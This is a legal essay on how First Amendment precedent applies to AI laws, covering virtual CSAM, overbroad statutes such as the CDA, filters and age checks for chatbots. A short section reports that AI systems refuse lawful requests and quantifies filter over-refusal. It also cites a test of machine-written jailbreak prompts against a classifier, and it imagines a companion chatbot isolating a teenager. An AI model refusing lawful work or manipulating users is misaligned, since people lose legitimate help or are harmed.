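Better technology does little to strengthen the argument that such images can be used to seduce children. Anderegg allegedly did send images to a child, and those charges are still pending. A ban on possession would let the police act earlier, but Kennedy's objection did not depend on how realistic the pictures were. The argument that such images encourage abuse needs evidence about viewers, and the government offered no new evidence.

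The market argument has changed more. Kennedy predicted that cheap substitutes would drive out real CSAM. The substitutes were not cheap when he wrote, but they are now, so his prediction can be tested. The 2003 Senate report gives reason to doubt it. The report called CSAM a by-product of child abuse, not the main reason for it, and an abuser who photographs his own crimes will not stop because a computer can make similar images. The same finding also weakens the government's case, because if the market does not drive most abuse, suppressing virtual images to shrink the market will not prevent much of it.

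Lee's point about training data could repair the government's argument, but only with proof that people abuse children, or circulate old pictures of abuse, to supply models. The dataset he mentioned contained existing images. A developer who knowingly keeps such files to train a model already violates the law against possessing real CSAM, so prosecutors can charge that developer without punishing everyone who has a virtual picture.

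Difficulty of proof is now the government's best argument. Investigators who cannot tell whether the child in an image is real may spend weeks looking for one who does not exist, which leaves them less time to find real children. In 2002 Thomas wanted to see evidence that prosecutions were failing. *Anderegg* was a poor case for presenting that evidence because the government conceded that the images showed nobody real. A stronger case would involve a defendant with pictures of unknown origin, and a record showing how often uncertainty had led prosecutors to drop charges or juries to acquit.

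Even then, the Court would have to explain why the other part of the PROTECT Act is not enough. Prosecutors can already charge a person who possesses an indistinguishable image and leave him to prove that no real child was involved. Someone who generated the image himself can often prove this from the files on his computer, but someone who downloaded it usually cannot, which was Kennedy's worry when he criticised shifting the burden of proof. The justices could help investigators and leave an honest defendant a possible defence by upholding the shift for indistinguishable images without approving a complete ban.

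A company that hosts an image model gains almost nothing from *Anderegg*, because *Stanley* has never protected a supplier. *Anderegg* mainly protects people who keep at home any images made with an open-weight model.

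## Overbroad definitions and the Communications Decency Act

Congress's 1996 ban on images that "appear to be" of children failed largely because those words also covered serious films. Earlier that year, Congress had passed an even more loosely worded law, the Communications Decency Act (CDA), to keep sexual material on the internet away from children. The law's challengers accepted that protecting children from such material is generally a compelling interest, but they won because of the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has since made challenges of this kind harder to win, but an AI law with the same faults would still be vulnerable.

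### How Congress passed the Act

According to Justice Stevens's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the CDA was one of seven titles in a telecommunications law whose main purpose was to reduce regulation. The other six came out of extensive committee hearings. Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the CDA's main provisions as an amendment on the Senate floor, and the Senate adopted them without a hearing. A committee then held a one-day hearing on "cyberporn", where Senator Leahy complained that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly" after an hour or so of discussion.

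Before Congress passed the Act, the Justice Department wrote that it could already prosecute obscenity, CSAM and the solicitation of children online. Some members of the House wanted to leave filtering to parents and predicted that "elusive terms" would produce a flood of lawsuits. Congress added their alternative, now known as section 230, but kept Exon's provisions. House and Senate negotiators also rejected amendments that would have limited the ban to material without redeeming value or to material "harmful to minors", a standard the Supreme Court had accepted for magazines in 1968.

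The Act created two main crimes:

- **Transmission.** It was a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone the sender knew was under 18.
- **Display.** It was a crime to send a "patently offensive" description or picture of "sexual or excretory activities or organs" to a specific person under 18, or to display one online where a person under 18 could see it. Community standards determined what was offensive.

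Each violation carried up to two years in prison. The Act did not define "indecent". Defendants could avoid conviction by proving they had taken "good faith, reasonable, effective, and appropriate" steps to keep minors out, or had required a credit card or an adult access code.

### What the trial court found

Twenty plaintiffs sued on the day the president signed the Act, among them Planned Parenthood, Human Rights Watch and a group called Stop Prisoner Rape. Apple, Microsoft and the American Library Association joined a second suit. A three-judge court heard evidence and made 410 findings of fact, 356 of which the two sides had agreed on. Several of these findings later decided the case:

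- People seldom came across sexual material by accident, because they had to take a series of steps to reach it and nearly all sexual images came with warnings.
- Nobody could reliably tell the age of a person using email, a newsgroup or a chat room.
- Websites could check credit cards, but the cost would force many non-commercial sites to close.
- The government had no evidence that a card or password proved its user was an adult.
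- Reasonably effective software for parents would soon be widely available.

The three judges unanimously blocked the indecency and display provisions. One of them, Judge Dalzell, pointed out that commercial pornographers would be relatively unaffected, since they already charged by credit card, and that the Act would fall hardest on groups that gave information away.

### How the Supreme Court took the Act apart

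Six justices joined Stevens's opinion, and the other two agreed with part of the result. The government relied on the 1968 magazine case, so Stevens compared the CDA with the New York law at issue there. The New York law let parents buy the magazines for their children, regulated only sales, and covered only material without redeeming social importance for minors. The CDA had none of these limits, and it treated 17-year-olds as minors, which the New York law did not.

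The government argued that "patently offensive" was not vague because it came from the *Miller* test for obscenity. But Congress had copied only one part of that three-part test and left out the requirement that the law name the sexual conduct it forbids. Stevens reasoned that a definition with three limits may be clear even if one of them is vague alone. His example was "trunk", which might mean luggage, swimwear or part of a tree, but is clear as one item in a description of an elephant.

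Stevens then considered the lawful speech that the Act would restrict. The government's expert admitted that using any of the seven words in Carlin's monologue might be a felony. Stevens thought the Act might also cover discussions of safe sex and prison rape, pictures of nude subjects, and arguably the card catalogue of the Carnegie Library. A father who emailed birth control information to his 17-year-old at college could go to prison if the college town found it offensive, even if nobody in his own town did.

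The government replied that adults could still say what they liked to other adults. That was true in theory, but in a chat room of 100 people, one person under 18 would make an indecent message a crime. Anyone who disliked the conversation could stop it by announcing that their 17-year-old child was present.

The defences did not solve this problem. The government suggested that speakers could "tag" indecent material so that parents' software would block it, but the software did not exist, and even if it had, no speaker could have known whether every parent was using it. The Court also listed narrower approaches Congress could have tried, such as exempting work with artistic or educational value, allowing for parental choice, and treating commercial websites differently from chat rooms. Congress had made no detailed findings on why these would not work.

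Finally, the government asked the Court to uphold as much of the statute as it could. The Court deleted the words "or indecent" from the transmission provision, which left a valid ban on sending obscene material to minors. It refused to narrow the rest because the statute contained no guidance on where to draw a line and because courts do not rewrite laws.

### What Justice O'Connor would have kept

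Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, saw the CDA as an attempt to create "adult zones" online. A nightclub bouncer can turn away children and admit adults. In 1997 most of the internet had no way to do this, so she agreed that the ban on displaying material could not stand. But she would have upheld the bans on sending material where the sender knew that every recipient was a minor, since that would not keep any material from adults.

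She also questioned how much speech the Act kept from minors that they had a right to see. The challengers had to show that the amount was substantial, and she noted that they had offered no examples.

O'Connor's approach suits a chatbot much better than it suited a chat room. A conversation with a hosted model usually has one human participant, so a provider that knows the user is 14 can refuse to write an explicit scene without restricting what any adult can say or read. Stevens's strongest example, the 100-person chat group, therefore doesn't support that provider's case. His objections to the words "indecent" and "patently offensive" apply just as strongly, because the provider still has to work out what those words mean.

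### Animal cruelty videos and the limits of good intentions

Thirteen years later a narrower-looking law failed for a similar reason. In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess a "depiction of animal cruelty" for commercial gain. It was targeting "crush videos", in which women slowly trample small animals to death for viewers with a sexual fetish. The videos seldom showed the women's faces, which made the cruelty itself hard to prosecute. But the government used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of pit bulls fighting and hunting, and he received a 37-month sentence.

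In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government first asked the U.S. Supreme Court to put depictions of animal cruelty outside the First Amendment by weighing the value of that category of speech against its cost to society. Chief Justice Roberts called this test "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the First Amendment already reflects a judgement that the benefits of free speech outweigh the costs, and that officials may not reopen the question whenever some speech seems worthless. He treated CSAM as a special case because the market for it was part of the underlying crime. A state therefore cannot justify banning AI companions from flirting merely by showing that the flirting does harm and has little value.

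Eight justices then found the law overbroad by reading its definition word by word. It covered any picture or recording in which someone intentionally "maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded, or killed" a living animal. Only the first three verbs imply cruelty. The conduct had to be illegal, but for any reason, so the law covered a picture of the humane slaughter of a stolen cow. The conduct also only had to be illegal where someone sold or possessed the picture. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so selling a hunting magazine there could be a federal crime. Hunting magazines alone brought in about $135 million a year, compared with about $1 million for crush videos.

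The animal cruelty law struck down in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) exempted depictions with serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical or artistic value. The government said this exemption protected hunting videos, but many of them are primarily entertainment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that most of what people say to one another has no serious value and is protected anyway. The similar exemption in *Miller v. California* works because it limits a category of sexual material that the state may already ban, so it cannot justify a ban on other kinds of speech.

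The government also promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. When President Clinton signed the law, he said it would cover only cruelty designed to appeal to a sexual interest, and Stevens's videos did not fit that description. Roberts cited Stevens's prosecution as evidence that such promises are unreliable.

Justice Alito, the only dissenter, thought the Court had strained to find the law overbroad. He would have read "animal cruelty" to mean acts that cruelty laws forbid, and those laws rarely cover hunting. He also wanted challengers to prove with actual facts that a law threatens lawful speech.

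Congress passed a replacement within eight months. It covers "animal crush videos" that show someone intentionally crushing, burning, drowning, suffocating or impaling an animal, or otherwise seriously injuring it. The video must also be obscene, and the law exempts hunting, fishing, normal farming practices and slaughter for food. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit upheld the law in the prosecution of a Houston couple. The law covers the videos that had alarmed Congress, but probably not the dogfight videos that Stevens sold.

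An AI statute could easily repeat the error of borrowing other laws' definitions of illegality. If a federal law forbade models to describe "conduct that is illegal where the user lives", a guide to growing cannabis would be lawful for one user and forbidden to another a few miles away, and a provider might well block it for both.

### Hansen and the demand for real examples

Alito's view has since gained support. Helaman Hansen promised hundreds of noncitizens a path to citizenship that did not exist. A jury convicted him of fraud and also of violating a law against "encouraging or inducing" someone to enter or live in the country illegally. He argued that the ban was overbroad because it could cover, for instance, a minister who welcomed undocumented people into a congregation.

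In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett read "encourage" and "induce" as criminal lawyers use them, to mean deliberately soliciting or helping with a particular illegal act. On that reading, the law did not cover the minister. Her opinion, quoted in the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Hansen*, requires an overbroad law's unlawful applications to be "realistic, not fanciful" and substantially disproportionate to the lawful ones. Justice Thomas suggested reconsidering the overbreadth doctrine. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had saved the law by giving it a meaning Congress had not written.

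The Court had refused to narrow the CDA in this way. The best explanation is that "induce" has a long history in criminal law, which gave Barrett a narrower meaning to adopt. "Indecent" had no comparable history for Stevens to draw on, and "harmful" has even less. *Hansen* therefore helps a state whose AI law uses established legal terms, but does little for one that uses everyday words of disapproval.

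### Counting after *Moody*

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case on the Florida and Texas social media laws, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts must weigh everything a law covers. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the Court said that nobody had examined the rest of what the laws covered.

Florida's law shows how much work it takes to weigh a statute's unconstitutional applications against its legitimate ones. Among other things, it prevents platforms from banning political candidates and requires them to apply their standards consistently. The trade associations that sued in 2021 returned with more evidence to Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, and both sides asked him to rule without a trial. He refused in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 18. He wrote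 that several provisions were clearly unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications. But the statutes apply to more than social media as people commonly understand it, and the evidence did not settle how those applications compared with the legitimate ones.

The associations had also brought a narrower claim, which covered only their members' websites and only when those sites arrange users' posts. Hinkle decided that this claim still concerned a whole group of companies and so required much the same comparison. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reported that he had set a trial for September 8, more than five years after the lawsuit began. In *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*, Masnick (2026) blames the Supreme Court for making a trial necessary. The delay has harmed the companies less than it might have, because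 a preliminary injunction has continued to block most of the provisions.

Hinkle's order also suggests that vagueness is an easier ground for challenging a law. Florida forbids platforms to place a candidate's posts "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than others". Every post in a feed is above or below another, so he wrote that a platform could comply only by shutting down. He thought this provision was probably too vague, and said that a single platform suing over vagueness alone might well have won without a trial. The Eleventh Circuit has reasoned that a law without any standards is invalid in every application, so a court would not need to count the valid and invalid ones.

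The CDA's display provision would probably still fail under these rules. In 1997 a website could not show something to adults without also showing it to minors, so nearly every application of the provision restricted adults' speech. The provisions on sending material to a known minor would have a better chance than they did in 1997. A challenger would have to produce realistic examples of lawful messages that they would prohibit, as O'Connor demanded, or persuade the court that "indecent" was unconstitutionally vague.

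### Drafting a ban on model outputs

Suppose a state legislator, worried about teenagers and chatbots, proposes this:

> No provider may allow a generative model to produce harmful or sexually explicit content that is accessible to a minor. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each output. It is a defence that the provider took effective measures to keep minors from the content.

The draft would certainly cover a chatbot that writes pornography for a 13-year-old, which the state may forbid. It would also cover:

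- the same pornography written for a 40-year-old, if a minor could open an account on the service;
- an explanation of how to use a condom, given to a 16-year-old;
- a summary of a novel that contains a rape;
- a picture of a nude in the style of Titian;
- an account of a wartime massacre, or a horror story;
- an argument for or against gun ownership, if an official considers it harmful.

The defence has the same flaw as the CDA, because a provider whose measures failed once may not be able to call them "effective". The safest response for a provider is to remove everything on the list for everyone. A challenger could probably get the word "harmful" struck down as vague. After *Moody*, a challenge to "sexually explicit" would need evidence of what people actually ask models for, which a provider's own logs could supply.

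A second draft might read:

A statute could prohibit a provider that offers a chatbot or image generator commercially from delivering sexual material harmful to minors to a user it knows to be under 18, if it also knows that its settings for that user permit such material. "Sexual material harmful to minors" would mean text or images that, taken as a whole and judged by what is suitable for minors, (a) appeal to a prurient interest under community standards; (b) depict or describe intercourse, masturbation or lewd exhibition of the genitals in a patently offensive way; and (c) lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. The prohibition would not apply if the user's parent has consented.

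| Change in wording | What it takes out of the ban | Why a court would care |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" no longer stands alone | War history, horror stories, political arguments | The word gave no standard, and the state may not ban speech just because it does harm |
| "A user it knows to be under 18" replaces "accessible to a minor" | Everything written for adults | This is the part of the CDA that O'Connor would have kept |
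| Named sexual acts | Ordinary nudity | *Miller* requires the law to specify the conduct |
| "Taken as a whole" and "serious value for minors" | Sex education, summaries of novels | The CDA had neither limit |
| "Commercially" | Hobbyists, schools and libraries that charge nothing | New York's magazine law covered only sales |
| Knowledge of the settings | A single failure of a working filter | Nobody at the provider sees each output |
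| Parental consent | A parent's own decision for a child | The magazine law left parents this choice |

A court would probably review the law as leniently as the Supreme Court reviewed New York's in 1968, mainly because the definition in clause 2 covers only material that minors have no constitutional right to receive. Clause 1 also does not restrict adults. The Congressional Research Service notes that in *Paxton* the Court distinguished Texas's law from the CDA on similar grounds. Texas used a definition based on obscenity, and adults could still reach the material once they had proved their age. Under the CDA, an age check was only a defence that a speaker could raise after being charged.

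The second draft has two weaknesses that better definitions can't fix. A provider that never asks its users' ages may never "know" that one of them is a minor, so the legislature would have to consider requiring age checks. The publisher of an open-weights model doesn't control its settings, so the law would hardly affect such models.

The draft also does not cover much of what worries parents about chatbots, including encouragement of self-harm. A legislature that wants to forbid that should do so in a separate section with its own definition. In *Reno* the Court could uphold the ban on obscene messages only because "obscene" and "indecent" were separate words in the text. If a single phrase such as "harmful content" covers both pornography and advice on suicide, a court that strikes the phrase will strike both bans.

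## Filters and blocking as the less restrictive alternative

A law that precisely defines the forbidden material can still fail in court. If it restricts speech that adults have a right to see, strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that no less restrictive alternative would serve the purpose at least as well. For example, if parents can block a channel on their own televisions, the government will struggle to justify taking it off everyone's. Challengers only have to name a plausible alternative, and the government must then show that it would work less well than the law. Listing the alternative's flaws isn't enough, since the law will have flaws too.

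The argument that filters and blocking would restrict less speech defeated a cable rule in 2000 and, after ten years of litigation, the statute Congress wrote to replace the CDA. Companies that already run filters on their models have an obvious reason to make that argument again.

### Cable signals that leaked

In the 1990s about 62 million American households had cable. Companies scrambled the sex channels so that only paying customers could watch them, but the common equipment only made the picture jump and roll and left the sound clear. In the government's brief to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, Waxman, Schultz and colleagues described a mother in Cape Coral, Florida, who found her eight-year-old son, seven-year-old daughter and a playmate watching one of these channels at four in the afternoon. A Californian taped what reached his set one morning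 and sent a copy to every member of Congress.

Section 505 of the 1996 telecommunications law, which also contained the CDA, required cable companies to block a sex channel's sound and picture completely for nonsubscribers or carry the channel only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, and in one survey 69 percent of companies chose the restricted hours. Since 30 to 50 percent of adult programming was watched before 10 p.m., Playboy lost much of its audience, including people in homes without children.

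Section 504 of the law was milder. It let any subscriber ask the cable company to block any channel, free of charge. For 14 months a court order stopped the government from enforcing the late-hours rule, so blocking on request was the only protection in force, and fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers asked for it.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the late-hours rule by five votes to four, even though that figure seemed to show that the milder tool had failed. Justice Kennedy considered three explanations for the low figure. Blocking might not work well, the companies might not have told parents about it, or the leaks might not have bothered many families. Only the first would have saved the rule, and the trial court had found the third just as consistent with the evidence as the first. Kennedy wrote that "the tie goes to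 free expression". The government had estimated that the leaks could reach homes with 29.5 million children, but it had not surveyed how many children saw anything, and it had only a handful of complaints from 16 years of broadcasts.

Kennedy also refused to presume that well-informed parents would fail to act, and he said Congress could fine cable companies that were slow to answer blocking requests. The deciding difference for him was that a cable company, unlike a radio station, could block a channel in one household and leave it on next door.

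Justice Breyer's dissent better describes how families behave. Under section 504 homes received the channel until somebody objected, while under section 505 they received it only if an adult asked for it. This matters for children whose parents are at work, and at least five million American children were home alone at some point each week. To use section 504, a parent had to know about it, discover what the child was watching, reach the company and wait for an installer. One subscriber reported that this took three weeks and numerous calls. Breyer pointed out that if more than 6 percent of subscribers had asked for blocking devices, the cost would have driven Playboy off the air. On those figures, blocking on request was less restrictive than the late-hours rule only if few people used it.

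The majority had the stronger argument about proof, because the government could have commissioned a survey but did not, even after the trial judges asked for better evidence.

### The Child Online Protection Act

Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in October 1998 in response to the CDA ruling. It covered only people who posted on the web as a business. Its definition of "harmful to minors" adapted all three parts of the *Miller* test to people under 17. A violation could bring six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, but a site could defend itself by showing that it had required a credit card, an adult access code or some other reasonable proof of age. COPA was similar to the second draft in the previous section, except that it applied to any page a minor could open, regardless of who was reading it.

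The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the next day with a group of web publishers that came to include the online magazine *Salon*, a condom retailer and a sex-education site for teenagers. The case went up to the Supreme Court three times:

| Year | Court | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | District court in Philadelphia | Blocked the law, because filters might protect children at least as well |
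| 2000 | Third Circuit | Kept the block, because "community standards" made the law overbroad by itself |
| 2002 | Supreme Court | Rejected that reason alone, left the block in place and sent the case back |
| 2003 | Third Circuit | Kept the block on several grounds, including milder alternatives |
| 2004 | Supreme Court | Kept the block, five to four, and sent the case to trial |
| 2007 | District court | Blocked the law permanently after the trial |
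| 2008 | Third Circuit | Affirmed |
| 2009 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear the case |

COPA never took effect. In the decisive ruling, *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that filters restrict speech where it is received, while COPA restricted it at the source. Filters do not affect adults without children, parents can switch them off, and no one faces criminal penalties. Filters might also protect children better. A witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material came from abroad, where COPA would not apply. A commission created by COPA had scored methods for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run by internet providers, 6.5 to filters on home computers, 5.9 to adult identification and 5.5 to credit card checks.

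Breyer dissented again, arguing that filters already existed when Congress passed COPA, so the majority was comparing the law with doing nothing, which is always less restrictive. He asked whether an age check would help on top of the filters families already had. Kennedy answered that almost any restriction would survive if the government only had to show that it added something. Congress also had options besides doing nothing, such as paying for better filters or encouraging parents to use them.

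Breyer thought Kennedy's rule would defeat almost any such restriction, since with enough money the government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed. The rule does have that weakness. A court can strike down a law because Congress could have funded a milder alternative, even though Congress then has no obligation to fund it.

### What the 2006 trial found

The justices wanted newer evidence because the record dated from early 1999. Judge Lowell Reed held a four-week trial in late 2006. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007), he found that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material and that most parents could install one in 10 to 15 minutes. He also found that about half of explicit websites were foreign.

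He also doubted that COPA would achieve much within the United States. Many minors had access to payment cards, and the card companies prohibited sites from using cards as proof of age. The Justice Department had told Congress in 1998 that enforcing COPA could divert prosecutors from more serious cases. Between 2000 and 2005, the department brought fewer than 20 obscenity cases that did not also involve crimes such as CSAM or the pursuit of a minor.

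The evidence on wrongful blocking was less consistent. A study the government had commissioned for another case found that three products blocked roughly 5 to 11 percent of the pages they should have let through. In the test the government's experts ran for this trial, AOL's filter caught 98.7 percent of the explicit pages that popular searches returned, but it also blocked 19.6 percent of the harmless ones. Reed rejected these experts' figures for wrongful blocking because they had sometimes tested filters on settings that also screened out subjects other than pornography. He also thought missed pornography mattered more than wrongful blocks, since a parent could add a wrongly blocked site to a list of permitted ones.

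Reed's treatment of foreign sites is open to criticism. The government's expert found that only about 12 percent of the explicit pages returned by ordinary searches were foreign. He set that figure aside and counted all the sites that search engines had indexed, though children mostly find pages by searching. Yet when he assessed filters, he noted with approval that filter companies concentrate on the most popular sites because children are most likely to visit them.

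The estimate of how much explicit material was foreign could have changed the comparison between filters and COPA. If half of all parents installed a filter that caught 95 percent of explicit pages, filters would block a little under half of the material across all children. If half of the material was foreign, COPA could not have done much better, even if every American site had complied. If only 12 percent was foreign, COPA could in theory have blocked 88 percent. Reed's other findings still counted heavily against the law, including evidence that sites were already moving abroad. The American share of free adult sites had dropped from 60 percent to 42 percent in five years.

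### The milder tool for a generative model

In the cable and web cases, the less restrictive alternative was blocking that parents controlled at home. A generative model can have several tools, controlled by different parties.

| Tool | Who decides | What it does well | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental settings | The parent | Keeps lawful adult material from a child | The child can open another account or use another service |
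| Account choices | The adult user | Prevents unwanted sexual material | Does nothing about material the user wants |
| The provider's filter | The company | Stops output that nobody has a right to receive | Restricts adults too if they cannot turn it off |
| Punishing the user | The state, afterwards | Deters people from harming others with the output | Comes after the harm, and some users are hard to find |

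Parental settings most resemble the blocking tools in the precedents. If a state forbade chatbots to write love scenes because teenagers might read them, a provider would argue that a parental setting was enough. Low use of the setting would not rebut that argument unless the state also showed that parents knew about it. After *Playboy*, the state's best course would be to require the setting, advertise it, measure how many families use it, and restrict the speech itself only if those figures show that the setting has failed. Breyer's objection is stronger here than it was for cable, because a household had only one cable company to call, while a teenager can use a dozen chatbots. A control built into the phone or computer would partly solve that problem. Reed gave weight to the one Microsoft was then adding to Windows.

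Account settings let a provider block material for each person, as cable companies did for each household. A state might be able to require providers to leave explicit material off until an adult turns it on. A switch that works immediately would avoid the written requests and long waits that counted against the rule in *Denver Area*. In 2003 the Court also accepted filters that are on by default when it upheld a law requiring libraries to filter their public computers, on the understanding that a library must remove the filter if a patron asks, as the ACLU recounts. That law was a condition of federal funding, so the ruling gives only modest support for a rule that binds private companies. A list of users who had switched on explicit material could also leak, which was one of the Court's worries in *Denver Area*.

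A provider's own filter helps the provider in court, because the state has to show what a ban would add. But a filter that the state orders for everyone is itself a restriction. Justice Kennedy preferred filters because adults could avoid them, so his reasoning does not cover a filter that nobody can turn off.

Tools controlled by a user or parent don't help when the output injures somebody else. A man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague will not switch on the setting that prevents it. The less restrictive alternative to a ban on models generating such pictures is a law that punishes him for making or sharing them, and a court would have to decide whether punishment afterwards protects the colleague as well as prevention would. COPA's challengers did not have to make that comparison because the filters they proposed were meant to protect the person using the computer.

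### How often filters block the wrong thing

Providers refuse some lawful requests even though no law requires them to. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) report that their think tank, The Future of Free Speech, examined six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad, vague company rules often led to undue restrictions. By April 2025 some models had become more open.

Anthropic has published error rates for a filter that blocks instructions for weapons such as chemical and biological agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The filter cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent. Error rates would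 probably be higher for sexual material, because romance novels and medical questions are much more similar to pornography than chemistry homework is to instructions for making a nerve agent.

Even a filter with a small error rate will wrongly block many lawful requests when unlawful ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are unlawful. Its filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the remaining 999,000. It therefore blocks 950 unlawful requests and 9,990 lawful ones, or more than ten lawful requests for every unlawful one.

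| Invented case, per 1,000,000 requests | Rightly blocked | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter above | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| A stricter setting that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
| The original setting, used only on children's accounts where 5% of requests are for forbidden material | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 |

The stricter setting stops 40 more unlawful requests and blocks about 40,000 more lawful ones. A provider that chooses its own filter has a commercial reason to avoid the stricter setting, because its customers will complain, but one that faces a $10,000 fine for each miss has a strong reason to adopt it. Challengers can use these figures to show that a penalty on outputs suppresses far more lawful speech than is apparent from its text.

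The arithmetic also weakens the claim that filters are mild. Reed could give wrongful blocking little weight because a parent could permanently unblock the site. A chatbot user's next question is usually new, so there is no list to correct. The filter works best on accounts where forbidden requests are common, which supports parental settings over a single filter for everyone.

### Where the argument fails

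Courts apply a weaker test to bans on obscenity and, since *Paxton*, to age checks for sexual material that is obscene for minors, so in those cases the state does not have to choose the least restrictive means. Justice Thomas, who wrote *Paxton*, had joined Kennedy's majorities in both *Playboy* and the 2004 COPA ruling. The Congressional Research Service notes that the *Paxton* Court distinguished COPA and the CDA as laws that offered an age check only as a defence.

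Filters may also fail as an alternative when the harm builds up slowly. A filter that checks messages one at a time can catch an explicit scene, but it may find nothing to block when a companion chatbot spends three months persuading a lonely teenager to stay home, because each message is affectionate and harmless by itself. A state with good evidence of such harm could argue that no existing filter addresses it, and would have a better chance of meeting its burden than the government had in *Playboy*. It would still have to explain why a milder measure, such as a time limit or a report to parents, would not be enough.

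The argument is weakest for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters and there is no account through which a provider could apply a parent's settings. Software on a family computer can still block a child from downloading or running the program, so a court could reach much the same result as in the COPA case. But no filter will stop an adult who controls the computer and wants to make an unlawful picture. In that case, the remaining options are to punish the user or forbid developers to publish such models.

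A ban on publication would not automatically be upheld if filters failed, since Kennedy wrote in *Playboy* that the lack of an effective blocking tool would not justify a restriction in every case. The ban would cut adults off from lawful uses of the model, and it would not reach the copies people already have or the files that developers post from other countries. The state would have to prove that, despite these gaps, a ban would prevent more harm than prosecuting the people who misuse the models. Reed's findings on foreign websites show how hard that can be.

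## Age checks for websites and chatbots

The cable and web laws that courts struck down because filters would restrict less speech all kept some lawful material from adults to protect children. A law that admits any adult who proves their age restricts adults less, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that such a law faces an easier test. That ruling concerned pornographic websites, but legislators now also want age checks on social media, app stores and chatbots, and judges disagree about whether legislators can require them.

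### From a Long Island shop to Texas websites

In October 1965, a 16-year-old boy bought magazines with pictures of nude women at Sam Ginsberg's stationery store and luncheonette on Long Island. A New York court convicted Ginsberg of selling them to a person under 17. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three, ruling that a state may adjust its definition of obscenity to the buyer's age, even though adults had a right to buy the same magazines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling rested on the state's interests in protecting the welfare of young people and supporting parents.

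The Court had already rejected a cruder method in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), when it struck down a law that forbade selling anyone a book that might corrupt minors. A shopkeeper can comply with both rulings by looking at the customer and asking for a driving licence if in doubt, but a website operator can't see the visitor.

The 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages, as shopkeepers must, if more than one-third of their material is sexual. They must check a government identity document or "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records. Texas can recover up to $10,000 for each day that a site knowingly fails to check, and $250,000 if a minor gets in, according to FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*. A site that knowingly ignored the law for 30 days could owe $300,000 even if no minor opened it.

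In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that states may forbid minors to see the sexual material at issue because it is unprotected for them, though protected for adults. The Supreme Court reasoned that the power to forbid includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban, and that asking for proof of age is ordinary, as it is in sales of alcohol and guns. On this reasoning, nobody, adult or child, has a right to see the material without first proving their age. Any burden on adults is therefore a side effect of regulating unprotected speech, and laws with only incidental effects on protected speech get intermediate scrutiny.

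Four earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny: the telephone case, *Reno*, *Playboy* and the 2004 ruling on the Child Online Protection Act. Thomas did not follow them because the laws in those cases also kept the material from adults. He also worried that strict scrutiny would endanger ID checks in shops, which even the challengers accepted.

Justice Kagan thought the four cases settled the matter, because the Texas law makes it harder for adults to see speech they have a right to see, and does so because of the speech's content. "Case closed," she wrote, as Howe reports in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*. In her view, a burden on speech is incidental when a rule about conduct occasionally affects speech, and a law triggered by the amount of sexual material on a website is nothing like that. She also stressed the risk to visitors' privacy, since a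 website that holds their identities alongside their viewing habits can sell the information, lose it to hackers or receive a subpoena for it.

The Texas law forbids sites and their contractors to keep the identifying information, with a fine of up to $10,000 for each instance. This reduces the risk of leaks, but visitors cannot confirm that a site has deleted anything. In *Denver Area*, the Court counted the fear of leaks against a cable rule, but the *Paxton* majority gave it little weight. The majority relied largely on the proposition that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" where it should have made an argument about privacy.

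### How far the ruling reaches

Every step of Thomas's reasoning depends on the premise that minors have no right to the material. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, concludes that the decision doesn't support state restrictions on news, music or friendly conversation. But the majority leader of Georgia's state senate claimed that, after the decision, a judge who had blocked the state's social media law had "no choice" but to let it take effect.

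The text supports Calvert, but it leaves two questions open. The Court did not decide whether Texas may require proof of age for the other two-thirds of a covered site, which might be film reviews. The Congressional Research Service also sees a possible broader reading, under which any law aimed at unprotected speech, such as fraud or defamation, would face only intermediate scrutiny for the lawful speech it also restricts. That reading would help a state defend an order that chatbots block fraudulent sales pitches, because the filter would also block some honest ones. The Eighth Circuit has already cited *Paxton* in upholding a ban on referring minors for gender transition procedures, and it treated the ban's effect on speech as incidental.

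### App stores

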